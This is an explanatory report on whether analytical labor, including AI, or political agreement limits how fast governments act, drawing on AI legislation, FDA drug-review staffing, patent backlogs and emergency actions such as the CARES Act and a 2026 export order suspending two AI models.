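A more professional legislature can even be slower to agree. Thad Kousser and Justin Phillips argued in *Who Blinks First?* (2009) that part-time legislators bargain from a weak position in budget negotiations with a governor because they need to get back to their other jobs. Full-time legislators can hold out for a better deal. Their advantage comes mostly from pay and long sessions, so an excellent AI analyst might not give it to a part-time legislator.

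On this evidence, analytical capacity has a clearer effect on a legislature's independence than on its speed. AI could let New Hampshire's legislators write their own bills instead of borrowing them, but those bills might not pass any sooner. The evidence applies less to highly technical laws, because legislators may have nothing suitable to copy.

### AI bills in the US Congress

Laws on AI are technical, and members of Congress drafted several quickly in 2026. On June 4, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft ran to 269 pages, and seven weeks later they introduced its central part, on the most advanced models, as the FRONTIER Act. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

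Getting a vote was harder. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, one senator was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", another wanted to ban superintelligence and a third had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the same week that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their joint bill.

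The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One dispute was over a provision that would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), organizations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to leave states free to go further. They also wanted binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

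By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
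| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three had become law by December 4. A lack of agreement is the more likely reason the original FRONTIER Act was delayed, because its sponsors had a finished text in July. Obernolte had also not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking. It is unclear from the reporting whether preemption prevented agreement, or whether House leaders opposed the bill, had other priorities or were waiting for a better one.

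It is too soon to call the other two deadlocked, because the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft had been out for only a few days. The differences between the three may also partly reflect missing analysis. Nobody has much experience of whether outside auditors can find dangerous behavior as well as government evaluators can. A convincing trial might change some members' minds, but it would not settle how much power the government should have over private companies.

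The government would also have a lot of thinking left to do after one of the bills passed. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim considers this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. During those 18 months, a new regulator would have to hire evaluators and write safety standards. AI could help with the standards, which might let Congress safely choose a shorter delay, but its members would have to agree to that as well.

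A president can skip most of this with an order. Yet The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order was stuck inside the administration. The order called for a self-regulatory organization, through which the companies that build the most advanced models would police themselves. Officials had circulated a draft, so the order was not held up for lack of a text. The public record does not otherwise show why it stalled. Advisers may have disagreed, lawyers may have found a flaw, or the president may not have wanted it.

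Another part of the White House, a superintelligence group called the SI Force, did manage to act. By early December, it had given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The advocacy groups had asked the Senate for something similar in September.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union finished a general law on AI, which took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force.

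| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| June 2023 | The Parliament settles its position |
| December 2023 | The Council and the Parliament reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI start to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models start to apply |
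| August 2026 | Original date for most duties on high-risk systems, since postponed |

Part of the early delay came from a disagreement that more research into AI would not have resolved. The Parliament's committees argued until December 2021 about which of them should lead on the law, then agreed that two of them would lead jointly.

Later the legislators also had to work out how to regulate generative models. The Commission had written its proposal before ChatGPT was released, and as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models". Better forecasting in 2021 might have avoided some of this work. But once the Parliament had drafted rules for these models, France, Germany and Italy objected to making the rules binding, partly because they feared for their own AI companies. Negotiators also disagreed over whether the police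 should be able to use live facial recognition. They reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. The dates do not show how much of the previous two and a half years went to research and how much to bargaining.

Once the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, consent was no longer the obvious obstacle. The act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and companies needed technical standards to know how to comply. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until, at the latest, December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It gave the missing standards as a main reason.

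Cognitive labor looks most like the binding constraint here, because the law was politically settled but still needed technical documents. However, companies had been lobbying for a pause and might have wanted one even if the standards had been ready. The standards bodies also work by consensus among experts from industry, national bodies and other groups, so a competitor can still hold up a finished draft. AI could have brought the standards forward by months if the committees were short of people to write the text, but it would have helped much less if they were arguing over how accurate a hiring system has to be. The public record does not make clear which was the case.

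## What happened when agencies gained staff or expertise

In 1992, the US Congress funded more staff to review new drugs. Nobody can go back and run a similar test on Europe's standards bodies to see whether more people would have delivered the AI Act's standards on time. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to send the FDA its clinical trial results, and FDA scientists decide whether the drug is safe and effective enough. From 1987 to 1992, approval took an average of 28 months. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act made companies pay for more reviewers, at first charging $100,000 for an application with clinical data. In return, the FDA agreed to review 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, and 90 percent of priority applications, for drugs that promised a real advance in treatment, within six.

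According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), the FDA increased the staff assigned to drug reviews from about 1,300 in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. This drop is consistent with a shortage of reviewers having delayed approvals, but approvals were already getting faster before 1992, and the new reviewers arrived with the new deadlines.

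### How much the fees sped up drug approvals

*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) allows for the earlier trend. It covers 662 approved drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between late 1979 and 2002, and adjusts for type of disease, priority status and other differences between the drugs. Approval times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year before the fees. They fell by a further 7.6 percent a year during the first five years of fees and a further 3.6 percent a year during the next five.

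| Year | Estimated average approval time without the fee acts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 24.2 months | 24.2 months |
| 1997 | 22.3 months | 14.9 months |
| 2002 | 20.4 months | 14.2 months |

By this estimate, the acts caused about 62 percent of the ten-month fall, and the rest would have happened if the old trend had continued. The acts had produced their whole benefit by 1997, although fee income kept rising. Berndt and colleagues think the FDA made the easiest improvements first.

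The fees had less effect on the total time it takes to develop a drug and get it approved. Clinical development typically takes two to four times as long as the FDA spends on the application, and the acts had no appreciable effect on it. If clinical development takes three times as long as approval, cutting approval time by 42 percent shortens the whole process by only about 10 percent.

Some of the approval time is also outside the FDA's control. The deadlines only require the FDA to reply, and the reply may be a list of problems for the company to fix. The months the company spends fixing them count toward the approval time. The FDA generally met its deadlines, but in the first five years of fees it approved only 14 percent of standard drugs within 12 months. Hiring more reviewers can get the list to the company sooner, but it doesn't shorten any extra trial the company has to run.

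### Staff or deadlines

Berndt and colleagues did not include the number of staff in their model, so their 62 percent is the combined effect of money, reviewers and deadlines. *Approval Times For New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) compared approval times with the number of staff at the FDA's drug center, using 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, including about 320 that had not been approved. Every 100 additional staff was associated with a review time 3.3 months shorter. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

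The figure depends on the statistical assumptions. The saving ranged from 2.4 to 6 months across five versions of the model in Carpenter's *Commands and Estimates*, which was published alongside the article.

The 100 extra people were about 8 percent of the drug center's average staff in those years, while the 3.3 months saved were roughly 13 to 15 percent of a typical approval time. If the extra staff had only sped up the work itself, they should have saved no more than about 7 percent. The larger saving fits the queue model, in which a little extra capacity greatly shortens the wait at a busy office. The deadlines, which came in as the staff grew, could also explain part of the saving.

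The estimate of 3.3 months saved per hundred new staff cannot hold for every number of hires. At that rate, the thousand people the FDA added would have cut 33 months from standard approval times, which were only 27 months to begin with. Approval times fell to 14 months, so even if the new staff caused the entire drop, they saved an average of 1.3 months per hundred. The first few hundred probably saved far more time than the last few hundred.

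Carpenter acknowledges that the data cannot fully separate the effect of staff from other changes at the same time. The models allow for a steady trend, but the deadlines arrived suddenly. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence on this point. It uses 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the agency was to approve a waiting drug in each month of the review, given the number of staff.

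The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a waiting drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped nearly twelvefold. Approvals had no such peak before the deadlines, and when the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it.

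In the same models, an extra 100 staff was associated with a roughly 10 percent higher chance of approval in any given month, even after accounting for the deadline peaks. This supports the view that labor was a constraint, but it does not show how much of the ten-month fall came from staff. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, because no group of drugs got the extra reviewers without the deadlines.

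A deadline can speed up an agency that has enough staff but would rather wait. Berndt and colleagues cite a long line of research arguing that FDA officials worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one. Congress can punish them for a drug that kills people, but few people notice the patients who die because a drug came too late. Under the fee acts, missing the deadlines could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees, so waiting became risky too. If the deadlines worked this way, they added something closer to political will than to cognitive labor.

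### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

Deadlines might also have saved time by making reviewers end their analysis too early. This matters for speed as well as safety, because patients whose drug is withdrawn have to wait for a replacement. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times, using approvals from 1993 to 2007. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

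Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link was no longer statistically significant. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 act. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, worked on both papers and so had some interest in the result, but that is no reason to doubt that the original data contained errors. The second paper also did not test whether rushed approvals were riskier, which could be true even if the average drug was as safe as before.

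Safety withdrawals are too rare to show whether the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made newly approved drugs less safe. GAO found that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10 percent in the eight years before the act to 3.47 percent in the eight years after it. Within the later period, the share rose from 1.56 percent for drugs approved in 1993 to 1996 to 5.34 percent for those approved in 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected that a handful of drugs could produce such a jump.

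Faster approval may have been worth some extra risk. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000. In a 2008 article quoted by Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and two other colleagues argued that the FDA could have reviewed drugs just as efficiently, without the extra risk, by relying more on staff and less on deadlines. If they are right, reviewers' labor was the main constraint on the FDA. The dispute over safety doesn't settle this, because it is about the quality of the rushed decisions.

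### Patent examiners

The US patent office also tried to shorten waits by hiring, with much less success. Its examiners search earlier inventions to decide whether a new one deserves a patent. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2007) reports that the office hired 3,672 examiners from 2002 to 2006 while 1,643 left, a net gain of about 2,000 in a workforce of nearly 5,000. The backlog had still grown by almost 73 percent since 2002, to about 730,000 applications. In 2008, GAO reported the office's estimate that hiring 2,000 examiners a year would still leave a backlog of about 950,000 by late 2011.

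The office was still short of labor because it could not add enough examiners to keep up with incoming applications. Without the new examiners, the backlog would have been even bigger.

Money was part of the difficulty. In 2004, for example, the office planned to hire 750 examiners but could afford only 443. A shortage of experienced people also limited hiring, because the office could take on only as many newcomers as it could train and supervise. Of the examiners who left, 70 percent had been there for less than five years, so much of the time senior examiners had spent training them was lost. In GAO's survey, 67 percent of examiners named the office's production goals as a main reason they might leave, although managers said that people mostly left for personal reasons. The office had not adjusted the production goals since 1976 to account for the growing complexity of applications.

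In Nextgov's *Patent examiners struggle with backlog* (2007), Robert Budens, the head of the examiners' union, said that automation would not affect how fast an examiner could read. That was reasonable given the software of the time. AI can now read an application and the earlier patents in minutes, though an examiner who has to defend the decision still needs to read some of them.

The office has recently got more work out of its existing examiners. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), the office required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded the use of AI search tools. The backlog of applications waiting for a first decision fell from 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. Over the same period, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11 percent.

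The two results are compatible because a first decision is often a rejection that the applicant can answer. Examiners who spend more time on first decisions have less time for the replies. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests for another round of examination have risen sharply, partly because the office reduced the first backlog. An office that measured only that backlog would appear to be getting faster even though applicants were waiting longer.

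These figures do not show how much the AI tools contributed, since the office also changed the workload and the training. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, thinks AI agents could shorten the review process to one year because examiners could then pick up the phone and have conversations (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). If a call clears up a misunderstanding that would have taken another round of letters, the AI saves that time as well as the time spent reading. This is a forecast, and the office does not yet have such a result.

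### When agencies lose staff

Staff cuts should be as good a test as hiring of whether staffing limits an agency's speed. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, an article on detecting heart damage caused by drugs, reports that the FDA cut about 3,500 positions in April 2025, affecting more than one in six employees. It warns that reviews may take longer because fewer people are available to process applications, but this is a prediction, not a measured delay.

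The total number of lost jobs is a poor predictor of how fast approvals will be. According to the article, the Division of Drug Information lost between 75 and 90 percent of its staff. That team handled safety reports and answered doctors' concerns. Losing those staff might hardly slow approvals, even at an agency short of reviewers, but doctors might learn of a dangerous side effect later.

It will also be hard to tell what caused any change in approval times. An application submitted just before the cuts would often not be approved until 2026, and the FDA was introducing AI tools in the meantime. The mix of drugs also changes. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that over half of the products approved since 1980 had used a special designation or a faster pathway. Berndt and colleagues estimated that a priority application took only 61 percent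 as long as an otherwise similar standard one. A rise in the share of priority drugs could therefore hide a slowdown in both priority and standard reviews.

The share of examiners leaving the patent office each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025. GAO calculated that unless fewer examiners leave, the office is unlikely to get the backlog below its goal of 599,000 before 2031, even with each examiner doing more. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the heavier workload might drive more examiners to leave, which would make the shortage worse.

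### Whether extra labor works best on similar cases

Unlike most new policies, drug and patent applications arrive one after another, under laws that already set out what an applicant has to prove. New reviewers can learn from earlier cases and each take a different file, and nobody has to reargue the agency's purpose. Disability claims and visa applications have the same basic form, so extra labor should help there for the same reasons.

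The FDA's record offers some support for this idea. Median approval times for biologics (medicines made from living sources) varied between 12 and 32 months from 1993 to 2001, with no clear improvement. Approval times for standard drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001. These less routine applications gained less from the larger staff.

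There are other possible reasons. The FDA receives few biologics applications each year, so a couple of difficult ones can move the median a long way. The 1997 renewal of the fees also gave reviewers extra duties, such as meeting companies on a fixed schedule during drug development. Berndt and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in their results between types of disease, but that is only weak evidence against the idea, because every type of disease has both routine and unusual drugs.

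The patent office handled similar cases under settled criteria, but its backlog still grew because it could not add capacity as fast as inventors filed applications. This suggests that extra labor shortens the wait when an agency already knows how to decide, has the authority to do so, and gains capacity faster than it gains work. That fits what happened at both agencies, though two is a small sample.

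### Why new policies may be different

The four FDA rules that GAO examined in its 2009 study took an average of seven years, while the agency was approving a typical new drug in a little over a year. The agency's scientists approve drugs by applying a standard that Congress has already accepted, but when the agency writes a rule, it has to set the standard itself, over the objections of the people who would lose by it.

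Approvals also need less attention from political leaders than rules do, and a rule would fare much worse without a senior official to back it. The FDA went for long stretches without a confirmed commissioner, including 640 days from 1997 to 1998 and 664 days from 2001 to 2002. Berndt and colleagues measured in several ways whether this slowed approvals and got conflicting results. Officials at the FDA and in the industry doubted that it made much difference, since a commissioner might step in on a controversial drug but rarely gets involved with ordinary ones.

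Some of the gap may still come from a shortage of labor. The fees could pay for drug reviews but not for the FDA's work on food or medical devices, which received a shrinking share of the agency's budget. The rules might also have come out sooner if Congress had paid for a thousand more people to write them, but nobody has tried that.

The closest evidence comes from *Rulemakers’ Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* (Liu 2024), which matched the careers of federal rulemakers with the history of their rules from 1999 to 2023. Rulemakers who had never worked outside the federal government turned a little over 70 percent of their proposals into final rules, compared with between 80 and 90 percent for those with the most outside experience. With more outside experience, the chance of an unplanned event, such as an extended comment period, a slipped timetable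 or the withdrawal of a rule already issued, fell from around 10 percent to under 5 percent.

Experience inside the government made no such difference. If rules were slow mainly because the procedure is complicated, that experience should have helped, since long-serving officials should know the procedure best. Liu suggests that people who have worked in industry, advocacy groups or state government know more directly what organized interests want. A former trucking executive at NHTSA might know which deadline the fleets would accept and leave out one that would start a two-year fight. An AI system could in principle supply some of this knowledge, but the knowledge saves time by reducing the work of dealing with opposition.

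The study does not show that outside experience causes any of this. Agencies may assign outside recruits rules that are likely to succeed. The result held when Liu compared only rules that shared several recorded characteristics, but a manager can know that a rule will be easy without recording it. Liu also did not measure how long the rules took from start to finish. Fewer unplanned delays should shorten the process, unless experienced rulemakers use the time they save to prepare the proposal more thoroughly.

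### How AI differs from hired staff

The FDA spent $347.6 million on processing drug applications in 2002, or roughly $150,000 for each of the 2,300 people assigned to reviews. AI can do much of the same reading and analysis for far less, so an agency could add more capacity than any legislature has ever paid for. The evidence from hiring covers only increases in labor of 10 or 70 percent, so it is a poor guide to the effects of such a large expansion.

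AI also avoids much of the patent office's training problem. Once a system can search earlier inventions in one field, the office can run as many copies as it can pay for, without the turnover it has when examiners leave after three years because of the production goals. But someone still has to find out where the system makes mistakes, and the people best able to do that are the senior examiners who were already too busy to train newcomers. They would do this once for each system instead of once for each recruit, which should save them a lot of time if the system doesn't change every few months.

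Where the law requires a person to sign a decision, a human recruit can eventually gain the authority to do so, but an AI system cannot. If AI cut an examiner's 20 hours on an application to five hours of checking before the signature, the examiner could decide four times as many applications. To increase output further, the office would have to hire more examiners, let them check less, or persuade Congress to let software decide. A hired economist can also meet with the White House and agree to a change on the agency's behalf, but an AI system could do this only if somebody had given it that power.

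Hiring an examiner also does not make it easier to file for a patent, but AI that can examine an application in an hour can probably also write one in an hour and answer every rejection the same afternoon.

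## Cases in which governments acted within days or weeks

Governments sometimes do in a week what usually takes years, and the steps they skip are a clue to what normally takes the time. In March 2020, as COVID-19 closed businesses, the US Congress passed the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act, which committed about $2.2 trillion to households, employers and hospitals. Senate Republicans introduced their bill on March 19. The Senate passed a heavily revised version 96–0 on March 25, the House agreed by voice vote on March 27, and the president signed it the same day.

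### Eight days to pass the CARES Act

Congress skipped the usual committee hearings and amendments. Senators negotiated directly with each other and with the Treasury, then put the result into an unrelated tax bill that the House had passed in 2019.

Senate Democrats blocked the CARES Act in procedural votes on March 22 and 23, 2020, and won more money for hospitals and stricter oversight of loans to large companies. Staff kept redrafting during the bargaining, so the time spent thinking can't be neatly separated from the time spent reaching agreement. But Republicans had a draft on the first day and still needed Democratic votes.

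A drafting mistake in the 2017 tax law forced shops and restaurants to deduct the cost of renovations over 39 years, although legislators had meant to let them deduct it immediately. Senators from both parties introduced a short bill to fix this in March 2019. The bill did not pass, partly because many Democrats did not want to repair a law they had opposed without getting something in return. Congress passed the fix a year later in the CARES Act. The text had been ready throughout that year, so a shortage of analysis cannot explain that part of the delay.

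Congress also created the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered small businesses loans that they would not have to repay if they spent the money mainly on wages. It gave the Small Business Administration (SBA) 15 days to write the rules and let it skip public comment beforehand. The SBA issued the first rule on April 2, six days after the act became law, and banks began taking applications the next day. The agency already guaranteed bank loans to small businesses, so it could expand an existing program.

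The government later had to do some of the work it skipped when it launched the Paycheck Protection Program, though this did not delay the first loans. Congress had to loosen the repayment terms in June 2020. The SBA's inspector general later estimated that about $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent, though the agency said the office's estimates were too high. In 2022 Congress gave prosecutors ten years to bring cases, so investigators are still making checks that nobody could have made in six days.

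### The good cause exception

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on US rulemaking, lets an agency skip the proposal and the comment period for good cause, which means that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency has to publish its reasons with the rule. According to GAO, agencies tend to cite "impracticable" when a legal deadline is too close, "contrary to the public interest" in emergencies, and "unnecessary" when comments could hardly change anything, for example because Congress has already dictated the rule's content. In 2021 several agencies used the exception for a rule against surprise medical bills, partly because patients who feared such bills might put off treatment.

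An agency that skips prior comment usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. GAO's August 2026 report examined 128 major rules that agencies issued without an earlier proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued at most ten a year before the pandemic, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Of the 128, 55 responded to COVID-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of those. For 14 of the 30 Paycheck Protection rules, the SBA relied only on permission from Congress.

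Agencies cut back on analysis as well as comments. Of the 55 pandemic rules, 18 (33 percent) reported economic effects, compared with 93 percent of the interim rules from before and after the emergency. Most of that drop came from the Paycheck Protection Program. None of its 30 rules reported economic effects, while 18 of the other 25 pandemic rules (72 percent) did. Agencies could apparently often produce some analysis even in an emergency, though GAO did not judge its quality or measure how long each rule took to write.

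Agencies that skipped the comment period before issuing a rule nearly always asked for comments afterward, but they often did not answer them. They asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules and received some on 109. They later replaced 52 of the interim rules with final ones, and in 49 of those cases they documented how they had considered the comments. They never issued final versions of the other 64, some of which probably covered temporary programs that had already ended. For the rest, the agencies avoided the work of replying, and people who had objected still had no answer.

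### Twelve days to reopen Interstate 95

On June 11, 2023, a tanker truck carrying gasoline caught fire under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and part of the highway collapsed. Officials expected the repair to take months. Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency the next day, which let the state hire contractors without the usual competitive bidding. Six lanes reopened on June 23.

The state used contractors who were already working on nearby sections of the highway, and crews worked around the clock. Engineers avoided the wait for a new bridge by having the crews fill the gap with lightweight gravel made from recycled glass and pave over it. Drivers used this temporary road during the many more months it took to build the permanent bridge.

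Waiving the bidding rules saved time, and so did cognitive labor, in the form of a good engineering idea. The idea saved far more time than the engineers spent thinking of it, because the project no longer had to wait for a bridge. An AI system that found more ideas like this could speed up physical work considerably.

Hardly anyone objected to rebuilding I-95 in the same place, and federal rules generally exempt such emergency repairs from lengthy environmental review. A new highway through a neighborhood would need a route, and some residents along it would probably sue. The I-95 repair is therefore good evidence of how fast a government can build when everyone already agrees on what to build, but much weaker evidence that waiving procedures would speed up a contested project.

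### One evening to withdraw two AI models

The US government acted even faster in June 2026, although the action was contested. Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About 24 hours later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide either model to any foreign national without a license.

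The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. A log kept by the programmer Willison (2026) shows that his access to Fable 5 ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

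Commerce could do this without a new law because Congress had given it broad powers over exports in 2018. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license, with no notice and comment. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

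The letter also bypassed most of those inside the government who could have blocked it. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce acted in an evening, but it is doubtful that the law covered remote access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model receives an answer, not the model itself. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, though a regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing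 law did not clearly cover it.

It is unclear how much analysis the government did before it acted. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics, that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to a center within the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Both had an interest in defending their accounts, and the government has not published the evaluation.

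The order took about a day to impose, but undoing it took 18 days of technical work and negotiation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Commerce let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

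Rasser's article in War on the Rocks distinguishes evaluating a model from having the authority to act on the result. In June the government had enough authority to act at once, but no agreed way to check the claim. AI could help with the checking, since trying the same prompts on rival models takes hours. That help could have changed what Commerce decided or brought the models back sooner, but it could hardly have made the original order much faster.

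The courts never decided whether the order was legal. Days before the order, Just Security had published a prediction that courts would immediately block a mandatory licensing system without plausible backing in a statute. Commerce did cite one. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

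Distrust may be the larger harm. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) expects customers to split their work among several suppliers and foreign buyers to treat American AI as something Washington can switch off, but gives no figures on what customers actually did. Maldonado also criticizes the two sides for settling through private letters, which left no published standard for the next dispute. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalized a voluntary framework in early August. It had still not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. Without a public standard, officials and companies may have to negotiate the next case from the beginning.

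An earlier action against Anthropic did end in a ruling. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, the president and the secretary of war declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that a judge struck this down in late August because it violated the company's constitutional rights. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify the decision "slim". More analysis might have produced a fuller record, but it would not have fixed a constitutional violation.

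### Skipping public comment without an emergency

The second Trump administration has also tried to speed up ordinary policymaking by avoiding notice and comment. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) tracks several of these attempts up to mid-June 2026.

| Action | Grounds for skipping prior comment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of a limit on showerhead water flow, April 2025 | The president had ordered it about a week earlier | No lawsuit |
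| More time for oil and gas companies to cut methane, July 2025 | Good cause | Final version in December, and a lawsuit against it |
| More time for steel mills to cut pollution, July 2025 | Good cause | Final version in December; a court heard the challenges to both versions together in May 2026 |
| More time for coke ovens to cut pollution, July 2025 | Good cause | The EPA withdrew the extension, then the president granted a two-year exemption; lawsuit pending |
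| Changes to immigration appeals, February 2026 | Exceptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs | A court struck down the main parts within about three months; the government appealed |

The EPA published the interim methane rule on July 31, 2025, and the final rule, which responded to comments, on December 3. Without the exception, the agency would have had to take comments first, which would have delayed the extension by roughly four months if it had worked at the same pace. Four months is short compared with the several years a significant rule can take, but the time saved mattered to companies facing a deadline.

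Environmental groups had sued over the interim rule, arguing that there was no emergency. Once the final rule came out, the court declared the case moot and never decided whether the EPA had good cause. Hart-Curran and Kranz conclude that the administration can win in practice by acting first. This tactic may not work everywhere, since the judges in the steel case may still issue a decision on the interim rule.

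In July 2025 the EPA said that operators of coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, could not meet the existing deadlines. In October it concluded that they would not face significant immediate difficulties, and in November the president exempted them, claiming that the timetable was impossible. Hart-Curran and Kranz think that ordinary notice and comment might have led to one consistent decision. Better analysis might have too. But the instructions from above probably changed much more between October and November than the facts about the ovens did, and neither comments nor analysis would have fixed that.

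Courts that reached the legal question have been skeptical. The judge held that the immigration rule was more than internal procedure because it would have made many people facing deportation lose their appeals by default. In December 2025 another court rejected a pause on federal approvals for wind energy because the agencies' only real explanation was that the president had ordered it. The showerhead repeal rested on much the same explanation, but nearly all showerheads already met the old limit, so hardly anyone had a reason to sue.

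Since February 2025, the White House has also pressed agencies to repeal, without taking public comments, regulations that it considers unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. Few agencies have done so. If they had only been waiting for political approval, they would probably have repealed many more. Their lawyers may expect to lose in court, which AI would not change. Agencies also have to find the regulations and write a defensible case against each one, and AI could do much of that work.

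### What fast action can prove

Most of these actions were fast because someone already had the authority to act, or because opponents suddenly had a reason to agree. That supports the view that consent is usually the binding constraint. But agencies often dropped analysis at the same time. A Paycheck Protection rule written in six days without comments or an economic study does not show whether consent or analysis would have taken longer.

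Crises also bring in more labor. Senators and their staff put other business aside in March 2020, and three shifts of workers a day is unusual for a road repair. A government that publishes more than 2,000 final rules a year cannot treat them all as emergencies. AI could provide emergency-level staffing for many more of them, but the president and the Senate leaders would still have limited time for them.

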